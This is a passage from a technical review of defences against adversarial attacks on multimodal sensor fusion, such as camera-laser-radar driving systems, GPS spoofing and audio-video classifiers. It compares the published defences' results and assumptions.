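| Laser depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
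| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Opinions, none | 79.8 | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Sound | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Words | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Ordinary fusion failed even though the two intact modalities held enough information for a good answer. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks, which resembles a vote, did no better, and its accuracy on verbs fell from 56.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent or less. The averaged outputs were raw scores with no upper limit, so one altered network could outweigh the other two.

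The odd-one-out defence beat the better of two earlier defences by 7.8 to 25.2 points on kitchen actions and by 19.7 to 48.2 points on object detection. On opinions, the paper's abstract gives gains of 1.6 to 6.7 points, but the smallest gain in its results table is 2.55 points.

Results differ between tasks according to how much the modalities overlap. On KITTI, car detection works almost as well with any one of the three inputs as with all three, with an average precision of 87.0 to 92.9 compared with 93.5. The odd-one-out network identified the altered input in 93.5 to 98.2 per cent of cases on KITTI and 73.4 to 88.6 per cent in the kitchen clips, where each modality carries more information of its own. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

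The researchers also replaced the odd-one-out network with one that chose at random. On the kitchen clips, accuracy under attack fell to zero, so identifying the altered modality was essential. On CMU-MOSI with altered sound, the random version scored 74.5 per cent, slightly more than the original network. Much of the gain on that dataset therefore came from training the fusion branches on altered data, and less came from comparing modalities.

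The network that identifies the altered modality compares features from inside each modality's own network. When it compared those networks' final answers instead, it identified the altered modality less often on all three tasks. In the kitchen clips, the rate for altered movement data dropped from 88.6 to 41.3 per cent. Separate answers make a conflict between sensors visible, but they may contain too little information to show which sensor caused it.

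An experiment without the defence shows why the defence needs separate feature extractors. The researchers treated three frames of a video as three views and altered one. A network that joined the frames at the start (early fusion) named the action correctly in 20.8 per cent of cases, while one that processed each frame separately and averaged the results (late fusion) reached 62.0 per cent. With five frames, the figures were 22.5 and 67.0 per cent. The extra unaltered frames helped late fusion much more, probably because early fusion lets the altered frame affect how the network processes the others.

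### Adaptive attacks and the cost on clean data

The results in the table come from adaptive attacks, in which the simulated attacker knew the whole model, including the odd-one-out network, and computed each change against the defended system. This matters because many defences work only against attackers who do not know about them.

In a weaker attack on the kitchen clips, the attacker computed the change from a classifier for a single modality, without knowing how the model fused its inputs or what the other inputs contained. Ordinary fusion still identified only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of verbs correctly, while the odd-one-out defence kept 53.2 to 58.0 per cent and the learned gate 52.0 to 56.9 per cent. This attack alone would have made the two defences look nearly equal, but the adaptive attack cut the gate's accuracy to between 21.3 and 35.9 per cent.

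Yang, Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that altered features directly and attacks that tried to force particular wrong answers. With the defence, the system still classified at least 45 per cent of verbs correctly in both tests. All the attacks on pictures and sound used a search of only ten steps, and a longer or better search might do more damage. The reported accuracies are therefore upper estimates of worst-case accuracy.

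The defence had little effect on accuracy on clean data. The average precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6, but when the researchers trained both models for equally long and tested them on three splits of the data, the gap was 1.5 points, within the variation between splits. On the other two tasks, clean accuracy for verbs and opinions rose slightly. Training the entire network on altered data reduced clean accuracy much more. On CMU-MOSI, it gave a clean accuracy of 61.2 per cent, compared with 82.0 for the defence, though its accuracy under attack was slightly better, at 69.9 to 74.4 per cent compared with 66.1 to 73.2.

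### Separating, repairing and reducing altered features

The odd-one-out defence accepts or discounts a whole modality. Wang and colleagues, who found in tests that an evidential method became more certain under attack, proposed a fix that works on parts of a modality. It is a form of disentanglement, which means splitting data into components with different causes.

The method first trains evidence networks on a mixture of clean and altered data, with a penalty when the views of one object lead to different predictions. For each number x in a view, it uses the evidence to compute a mask m between 0 and 1. It treats mx as trustworthy and (1 − m)x as suspect, so a value of 10 with a mask of 0.8 splits into 8 and 2. A repair network turns the suspect part into something more useful for classification and adds it back. Further weights reduce the influence of features that still provide little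 evidence. Finally, the method merges the views with the same reduced form of Dempster's rule as the earlier evidential methods.

The next table compares its accuracy with that of the best rival on each dataset. In the attacked columns, one randomly chosen view was altered, and the rivals include versions that also trained on altered data.

| Dataset | Disentanglement, clean | Best rival, clean | Disentanglement, attacked | Best rival, attacked |
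|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 97.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| Scene | 74.4% | 73.2% | 48.7% | 42.7% |
| Leaves | 97.9% | 98.4% | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | 46.7% | 43.8% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| MSRC | 99.5% | 98.1% | 89.1% | 83.8% |
| Fashion | 99.0% | 98.9% | 91.2% | 90.7% |

The method's advantage under attack is large on PIE, but on NUS-WIDE it is smaller than the variation between runs. On MSRC the lead is 5 points, or about two of the 42 test images. The paper reports 7.6 points there because it compares the method with the best rival trained on altered data, although a rival trained without it did better.

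Training on altered data was an unreliable defence by itself. It raised the accuracy of ECML, the evidential method in the earlier example, from 18.3 to 90.7 per cent on Fashion but lowered it from 41.6 to 7.5 per cent on PIE.

On PIE, the full method was 89.0 per cent accurate under attack. Removing the repair network lowered accuracy to 82.8 per cent. Removing the final weights, the step most like a reliability weight, had the smallest effect, lowering accuracy to 87.8 per cent. Without the separation step, accuracy was only 5.4 per cent, far below that of undefended ECML. This figure probably overstates the value of separation, because it reflects how badly the remaining parts work without the mask.

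On MSRC, the method's uncertainty estimate stayed near its normal level when an attack altered a few views and rose as the attack altered more.

The researchers trained for different lengths of time in the clean and attacked settings, so the clean results may come from separately trained models and do not show how much the defence reduces performance in normal use. The formula for the mask also includes random numbers, which can make a standard attack search less effective without making the model safer. The main tests do not include an attack adjusted for this randomness.

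### Correcting a model's preference for one modality

Another approach makes the model less dependent on any one modality, so that an attack on the one it relies on most does less damage. Yang, Wei and colleagues, the separate group that derived the earlier bound on safe changes, used that bound to design a training method. It first adds a penalty that enlarges the network's smallest margin, usually that of the modality it relies on least. It then freezes the rest of the network and adjusts the weights of the modalities to raise the bound.

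The researchers tested the method on Kinetics-Sounds, where their networks relied mainly on sound. The table gives the percentage of clips classified correctly.

| Training | Clean | Picture altered | Sound altered | Picture missing | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Ordinary, corrected | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
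| Adversarial, corrected | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

Preference correction tripled the accuracy of ordinary training under altered sound and also improved clean accuracy. The gains were largest when sound was missing, because the network had learned to use the picture. But the corrected network was right only 32.7 per cent of the time with altered sound, compared with 59.1 per cent with no sound, so the system can usefully fall back on the picture but still needs a way to detect when it should.

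The effect depends on the model and the data. On UCF101, a set of action videos, correcting ordinary training raised accuracy only from 43.1 to 43.3 per cent when the stronger attack altered both inputs at once. On a transformer, the researchers could apply only the first stage, because that design mixes sound and picture too early for the second. The transformer's accuracy under single-modality attacks changed by between −0.3 and +1.7 points.

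*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* describes a related method that estimates how easily each modality's features can change the answer and penalises that sensitivity in training. It improved accuracy under attack by up to 12.7, 22.2 and 11.2 percentage points on three datasets. The last gain, on AVMNIST, which pairs images with sound, raised accuracy under attack from 1.6 to only 12.7 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 67.7 to 62.2 per cent.

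### Routing around a failed sensor

Recent driving systems also learn to switch between sensors, but most are designed to handle breakdowns rather than attacks. Ordinary camera-laser models often need this ability, since several of them detect almost nothing when all the laser data are lost, even though the cameras still work.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, built a model called MoME with three decoders, the parts that turn features into detected objects. One uses the camera, one uses the laser scanner and one uses both. For each possible object, a router examines the features near its location and chooses a decoder. The researchers trained the router by removing the camera data in a third of cases and the laser data in another third, and used what was missing to determine which decoder it should choose.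 On a version of nuScenes with simulated failures, losing the laser data reduced the mAP of CMT, a strong earlier model, from 0.703 to 0.383. MoME scored 0.042 higher than CMT in that test, so a large loss remained. Its gain over CMT was 0.019 without camera data and 0.067 when the scanner covered only part of its surroundings.

A simpler design would run all three decoders and keep the answer with the highest confidence score. Park and colleagues rejected it because the decoders' scores were not on a common scale, so a worse detection could be chosen. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports a related failure outside driving, in a study that combined text with tables of data. Choosing by confidence did no better than simple fusion during an outage, because the damaged channel's confidence scores stayed high. A gate based on a separate measure of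 competence reduced the error rate from 45.0 to 30.9 per cent when text failed on one dataset, but it had almost no effect when text failed on another. It also raised the error rate on the first dataset from 22.7 to 25.4 per cent when nothing was wrong.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, gave the camera two paths into the fused map of the road. One uses data from the laser scanner to place image features in space, and the other works without it. A router mixes the two paths according to summary statistics of the laser features. With no laser data, mean average precision (mAP) was as high as 0.347, compared with 0.0 for the original models, and performance on clean data improved slightly. The researchers state that the router's output is not a calibrated estimate of the scanner's reliability. The output also does not cap the scanner's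 influence, because the laser features enter the fusion separately as well.

Both teams tested missing or damaged data and simulated bad weather. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, which balances the sensors by learned confidence scores, also addresses malfunctions. None of these tests shows how a router would respond to an adversary. A false laser scan can have ordinary statistics, which makes it harder to recognise than an empty one, so a router trained on missing data may not switch. False data can also be worse than none, as the altered-sound results above show. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) found that partly corrupted readings from radio tags could do more harm than missing ones, even without an adversary.

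### When agreement misleads

All defences that compare sensors need uncompromised sensors that agree with one another. Roheda and colleagues relied on such agreement in one of their rules for finding damaged sensors, which flags a sensor when its features lie far from those of the majority. The rule fails once half of the sensors are damaged, as theory would predict. They also tried comparing each sensor with records of its healthy behaviour, which needs no majority, but a plausible false signal could pass that check.

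The odd-one-out network is designed for attacks that alter at most one modality, but the three modalities in its tests were not fully independent. On KITTI, the camera image and the stereo depth map come from the same pair of cameras. In the kitchen clips, the movement data come from the same video as the picture. An alteration in front of one camera could therefore change two of the three inputs, and the network might then identify the unaltered laser scanner or microphone as the odd one out. The experiments did not test this because they altered each input separately on a computer.

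When a system has only two sensors and they disagree, it cannot use a majority vote to decide which one to discount. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes using consistency over time as additional evidence, but leaves open how well such a system would choose between the sensors or handle unfamiliar alterations.

Uncorrupted inputs can still contain the answer when they are in the minority. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaces one or more of a matching picture, sound and text with unrelated content. When two of the three were replaced, people judged that a model should decline to answer in at most 4 per cent of cases, because the remaining one was usually enough. A rule that looks for a consistent majority could not find one in these cases, because the two replacements were usually unrelated to each other.

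These defences can also learn to exploit peculiarities of the attacks used in training. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* reports a variant that also penalised the size of the features. In the main tests, it scored 72.8 to 75.8 per cent under attack, compared with 65.6 to 68.6 for the standard version. That attack limited each change in proportion to the size of the features, so a network could resist it by making its features small. When the researchers altered the inputs instead, the variant kept only 2.8 to 29.5 per cent, while the standard version kept 9.6 to 53.7. The fully trained network that Yang, Lin and colleagues used for comparison on CMU-MOSI was more accurate on altered data than on clean data, which suggests that it had learned to exploit traces of the attack.

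According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), training a model against attacks on one channel can make it more vulnerable to attacks on the others. A designer who hardens only the camera should therefore test the laser scanner again.

The system can still discount an unaltered sensor when that sensor is the only one to detect something. In the earlier example, a building hides the emergency vehicle and only the microphone detects its siren. The branch without the microphone gives a score of 0.05 for an emergency vehicle, and the branches with it give 0.9. If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.6 that the microphone has been altered, the fused score is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39, and the system misses the vehicle.

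Training can reduce this risk because ordinary recordings contain disagreements between unaltered sensors, and the network learns to treat these as clean. But on unaltered kitchen clips, the network correctly reported that nothing was altered only 66.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy at recognising the action did not suffer, probably because two modalities were often enough. When a building hides the ambulance from the other two sensors, the same mistake would make the system discount its only evidence.

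## Defences that check, authenticate or limit each sensor

The odd-one-out network learns from examples when to discount a sensor. Designers can also write explicit rules that test whether two sensors agree, require proof of where a signal came from, or cap how far one sensor can change the result. Such rules are easier to inspect than a trained network, but each assumes some limit on what the adversary can do.

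### Predicting one sensor from another

A cross-sensor consistency check uses one sensor's data to predict what another should report, then measures the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and colleagues outline such a design. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances that the camera and the radar give for the same object, and σ₁ and σ₂ their stated uncertainties. The disagreement is

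e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the camera gives a distance of 30 metres and the radar gives 20, each with an uncertainty of 1 metre. The score is the gap between the readings divided by the sum of their uncertainties, which is 5. If fog raises the camera's stated uncertainty to 9 metres, the score falls to 1, which is reasonable because such an uncertain reading is largely consistent with the radar's. If an attack makes the camera overconfident and lowers its stated uncertainty to 0.25 metres, the score rises to 8, so false confidence makes this check more sensitive.

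The score does not show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from the previous one and the car's own movement, then comparing each sensor with that prediction. If the system expects a van 21 metres ahead, the radar's reading of 20 metres fits the prediction, but the camera's reading of 30 metres does not. This helps against a sudden change, but false data that change gradually can also distort the prediction, as in the take-over effect.

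If the disagreement is mild, the system lowers the suspect sensor's weight, either everywhere or only in the affected part of the scene. If it is severe, the system switches to a separate pathway that uses the camera alone or mainly the radar. If neither pathway is good enough for driving, the car has to slow down or stop safely, so every false alarm at this level interrupts the journey.

Zhou and colleagues present this design as a direction for research and did not evaluate it. They ask that future tests include moderate alterations and types of alteration absent from training. They also want to know whether the system identifies the correct sensor as unreliable and how much delay the checking adds.

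### Results from tested checks

Shahriar and colleagues tested a check against their own attacks, which use late sensor data. The check measures how similar the camera's and laser scanner's features are over three successive messages, learns the normal pattern from unaltered data and flags departures from that pattern. Against a constant attack, which leaves a lasting mismatch, it scored 0.968 on KITTI and 0.985 on nuScenes. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still called for more robust defences and suggested adding data on the car's motion.

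A score near 1 does not guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms, because that number depends on the threshold. A car that runs a check ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per check would have six false alarms a minute. The test of the lane-line check described earlier is more directly useful, because its results include both false alarms and how far the car had deviated before detection.

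Sensors can disagree even when none is under attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of false laser detections, gives the example of a camera that misses a real obstacle in low light while the laser scanner detects it clearly. A check that simply required the two sensors to agree would discard the correct detection. A better check would have to account for the conditions and each sensor's limits, which the study describes as a difficult research problem. The study also proposes adding a thermal camera, which would record only the background temperature where a false object was reported, although a real parked car that had cooled to that temperature might look much the same.

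Like the trained defences, these checks need an unaltered sensor for comparison. In simulations on 400 KITTI scenes, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) found that false camera and laser data that agreed with each other deceived a fusion model in 85.5 per cent of cases.

### Authenticated satellite signals

Authentication tests where a signal came from, so it can expose a false signal that looks plausible. The US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a scheme for civilian GPS called Chimera, in which satellites insert encrypted markers into their signals. Nobody can predict the markers, but a receiver can verify them afterwards with a digital signature. A receiver on its own can do this every three minutes, while one with a secure internet connection or a support service can do it every 1.5 or 6 seconds. A two-minute attack, like those that defeated Apollo's filter on recorded drives, could therefore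 finish between the checks of a receiver on its own.

Dai, Mina and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication*, tested a way to cover the three-minute gap. Their system combines measured distances to the satellites with laser odometry, which works out the car's movement by matching successive laser scans. Between authentications, it works as follows:

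1. The system estimates the car's path over the last ten seconds from both sources.
2. It compares each measured satellite distance with the distance that this path implies, squares the difference and divides it by the normal error variance.
3. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the system recalculates those ten seconds from laser data alone and ignores the satellites from then on.
4. The next authentication overrules the test. If it succeeds, the system uses satellite data again. If it fails, the system continues on laser data, and the car could pull over.

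The designers decided beforehand to trust the laser scanner whenever its data conflicted with the satellite data. If an attack altered the laser data instead, the same test could make the system discard correct satellite data.

The researchers used laser data from four KITTI drives and simulated the satellite data. Before the attack, errors stayed below 5 metres. From the 100th second, the false position moved away from the true one at 0.5, 1 or 2 metres per second. Laser odometry alone drifted by roughly 100 metres or more over 200 seconds. With the defence, the error stayed below that drift on all four drives, whereas without it the fastest attack pushed the final error above the drift on two. The defence therefore prevents false satellite data from making the position estimate worse than it would be with no satellite data, but a car that falls back on laser odometry still gradually loses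 its position.

The test detected a drift of 1 metre per second in all ten runs, after 11.2 seconds on average. By then the false position was about 11 metres off. That delay may be acceptable for a system whose normal errors reach several metres, but it is too long for Apollo, where a deviation of less than a metre could take the car off a local road. Of 100 three-minute runs without an attack, 9 had a false alarm. Each false alarm would leave the car relying on laser odometry until the next authentication.

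With a two-second window, the system raised so many false alarms that it performed much like laser odometry alone. Longer windows discard more genuine data after an alarm. The ten-second version also ran slower than real time, taking between 1.1 and 2.6 seconds to process each second of driving. The researchers chose a gradual drift because sudden jumps are easier to detect, but they did not adapt the drift to stay below the detection threshold. An attack that stayed below the threshold could last until the next authentication, but its errors would have to be small enough to pass as noise.

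### Equal votes

Other defences limit the harm a sensor can do if its readings are false. Interval fusion does this with fixed ranges, and a simpler method gives every sensor one vote.

Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Proximity Detection in the Face of Context-Manipulating Adversaries*, tested equal votes in systems that decide whether two devices, such as a car and its key, are close together. Each device senses its surroundings, and the system checks whether the readings match. An adversary tries to make a distant key seem close by altering what some of the sensors receive. The researchers compared a single classifier that uses all the sensors' features with a majority vote among separate classifiers. The table gives the percentage of distant pairs that each system wrongly accepted as close.

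| Altered sensors | Combined features | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sound | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bluetooth | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| WiFi | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| Sound and Bluetooth | 3.6 | 96.0 |
| Sound and WiFi | 100 | 96.0 |
| Bluetooth and WiFi | 99.8 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

The combined classifier relied so heavily on WiFi that altering the WiFi data was enough to defeat it. Giving each sensor an equal vote reduced false acceptances under this attack from 99.8 to 8.0 per cent. But without an attack, the system then wrongly rejected 12.0 per cent of close pairs, up from 1.4 per cent. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.977 to 0.925.

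The vote failed once the adversary controlled two of the three sensors, as expected of a majority vote. It also made the two weaker sensors, sound and Bluetooth, worth attacking, because altering both defeated the vote in 96 per cent of cases but hardly affected the combined classifier.

How well voting works depends on how good the remaining sensors are. The three sensors in this system were all fairly good on their own, with F1 scores between 0.857 and 0.989. A second system sensed altitude, humidity, gas and temperature. When its altitude readings were altered, equal voting reduced the false acceptance rate only from 55.1 to 33.1 per cent. Without an attack, equal voting raised the rate from 7.5 to 13.0 per cent. It also did worse than the combined classifier when any one of the other three sensors was attacked.

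Suppose one sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Following the best sensor gives 90 per cent accuracy, while a majority vote gives 79 per cent. If an adversary makes the best sensor always wrong, following it gives zero accuracy. The vote is then right only when both weak sensors are, which is 36 per cent of the time and still too low to rely on.

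Shrestha and colleagues also tried a compromise with seven sensors, which they grouped into sound, radio and physical measurements, giving each group one vote. When the adversary altered Bluetooth, the false acceptance rate was 36.9 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when the features were combined. Without an attack, the F1 score fell only from 0.990 to 0.980. The researchers had shown on real devices that the sensors could be manipulated, but they calculated the false acceptance rates by changing recorded data.

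### Trust scores

Unlike an equal vote, a trust score depends on how well a sensor's past reports have matched other evidence. It also differs from signal quality, which describes a measurement at one moment. A camera in fog has poor signal quality but can deserve full trust if its stated uncertainty is correct. A sensor that delivers sharp but false data deserves no trust, even though its signal quality is good.

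Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, developed trust scores for networks in which cars and roadside sensors send the objects they detect to a central computer. The computer keeps a score for every sender and every object:

trust = α / (α + β),

where α grows with each agreement and β with each disagreement. A sender gains trust by reporting objects that trusted senders also report. It loses trust if it misses a trusted object that it should have seen. The laser data indicate which areas each sender can see, so a sender is not penalised for missing a car behind a building. This deals with one common reason why intact sensors disagree.

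Suppose α and β both start at 1, which gives a trust of 0.5. After 18 full agreements, trust is 19/20 = 0.95. Three full disagreements would then lower it to 19/23 = 0.83. The designers wanted trust to build slowly and fall quickly, so they let disagreements count for more. If each counts nine times as much, the same three disagreements lower trust to 19/47 = 0.40. The system can multiply a sender's Kalman gain by its trust, which would lower a gain of 0.8 to 0.32. Without new evidence, trust gradually returns towards its starting value.

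The researchers tested the method in simulated traffic at road junctions, with four senders. They measured error with a score that combines position errors with missing and extra objects. When one sender reported false objects that stayed in place, trust scores removed 94 per cent of the error that the attack had added. When two senders reported false objects that moved at random, the average reduction was 76 per cent. In a third test, one sender failed to report two real objects. The other senders' reports made up for the omission even without trust scores, but the method still identified the faulty sender.

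The two altered senders out of four probably invented different objects, so no other sender supported their false objects. This would explain why the result seems to break the one-half limit. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers could confirm each other's false objects. They add that a system can tolerate more bad senders if it has good reason to trust certain senders from the start, though mistaken initial trust would do harm.

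*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) applied the idea to simulated drones that share detections and keep their own trust scores. When some drones began to report false objects, precision fell at first with or without the scores, but with them it recovered to its level before the attack. The delay is unavoidable because a sender with a good record keeps its influence until disagreements accumulate, and a car could crash in that time.

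Trust estimates became more accurate as the number of drones rose from 10 to 50, because more of their views overlapped. If only one drone could see an area, there was no data from other drones to show that an object there was false. Performance declined as the share of attacked drones rose to 80 per cent, but remained better than without trust scores. Both studies scored whole vehicles or roadside units. A single car could keep similar scores for its camera, laser scanner and radar, but it would have far fewer sources to compare.

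### A guarantee from random samples

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The defence picks a small random sample of elements, such as video frames or pixels, from each modality and runs a network on that sample alone. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If an attack alters only a few elements, most samples contain none of the altered ones.

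Let q be the probability that a sample contains no altered element. The attack can then lower the leading answer's share of the samples by at most 1 − q and raise a rival's share by at most the same amount. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer cannot change if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − q),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the leading answer and the runner-up. The altered elements may take any value, and the adversary may know everything about the network. The method estimates the shares from a limited number of samples, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the researchers set at no more than 0.1 per cent.

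The test used RAVDESS, a set of clips in which actors express emotions. Each sample kept 5 of a clip's 108 video frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames. If an adversary alters 8 video and 8 audio frames, q, the chance that a sample contains no altered frames, is 0.61, so the leading answer must be 78 percentage points ahead of the runner-up to be guaranteed. The method guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40 per cent of the test clips. An earlier certified method, set to have similar accuracy without an attack, guaranteed none.

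With ten altered frames in each modality, the guaranteed share fell to zero. The required lead is then 93 points, but even 100 agreeing samples show only that the leading answer's true share is at least about 91 per cent, so no clip can qualify. More samples could therefore extend the guarantee somewhat, but would require more computing. The guarantee is also a lower limit, so a network may withstand many attacks that the guarantee does not cover.

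The formula gives a smaller required lead when an attack alters only one modality. If the audio is intact, an adversary can alter ten video frames before the required lead reaches 78 points, compared with eight video frames if the adversary also alters eight audio frames.

These limits cover very few kinds of physical interference. Eight audio frames are about a hundredth of one per cent of the soundtrack. The guarantee does not apply to masking noise, which changes almost all of the soundtrack, or to dirt on a lens, which can affect every video frame.

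The method also makes the network decide from about 5 per cent of the video frames and 1 per cent of the sound. Networks with ordinary training did poorly on such samples, so the researchers retrained them with most of the data removed. The comparison with the earlier certified method does not measure how much less accurate the defended network is than an undefended one. Each decision also takes 100 runs of the network instead of one.

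A designer can adjust each sensor's sample size to suit the likely threat. In a test where a model identified the road surface from a colour image and a depth image, sampling fewer depth pixels gave stronger guarantees when the adversary could alter more of those pixels. Choosing a smaller sample limits an exposed sensor's influence in advance, without estimating its quality at the time.

### How the assumptions compare

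The table compares the tested defences by the assumption each needs, the kind of degradation it addresses and whether it faced an adaptive attack.

| Defence | Main assumption | Degradation addressed | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-laser timing check | One sensor is intact and both detect the same scene | False confidence | No |
| Authentication with laser odometry | Laser data are genuine | False confidence in satellite data | No; a gradual drift that ignored the threshold |
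| Equal votes | Most sensors are intact and useful on their own | Unnoticed degradation and false confidence | Partly; tests covered every combination of three sensors |
| Trust scores | Views overlap and attackers do not coordinate | False confidence, after a delay | No |
| Random samples | The number of altered elements stays within a limit | Any kind, within that limit | Yes; the proof covers every attack within the limit |

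Most of these defences address false confidence, which reliability weights handle worst. The weights are still useful when the system detects that a sensor has degraded, and some defences give up part of that benefit. With equal votes, for example, a camera counts as much as a working radar even when the system has detected that the camera is blind in fog. A designer could let the system withdraw the camera's vote, but an adversary could then remove a good camera from the decision by making it appear blind.
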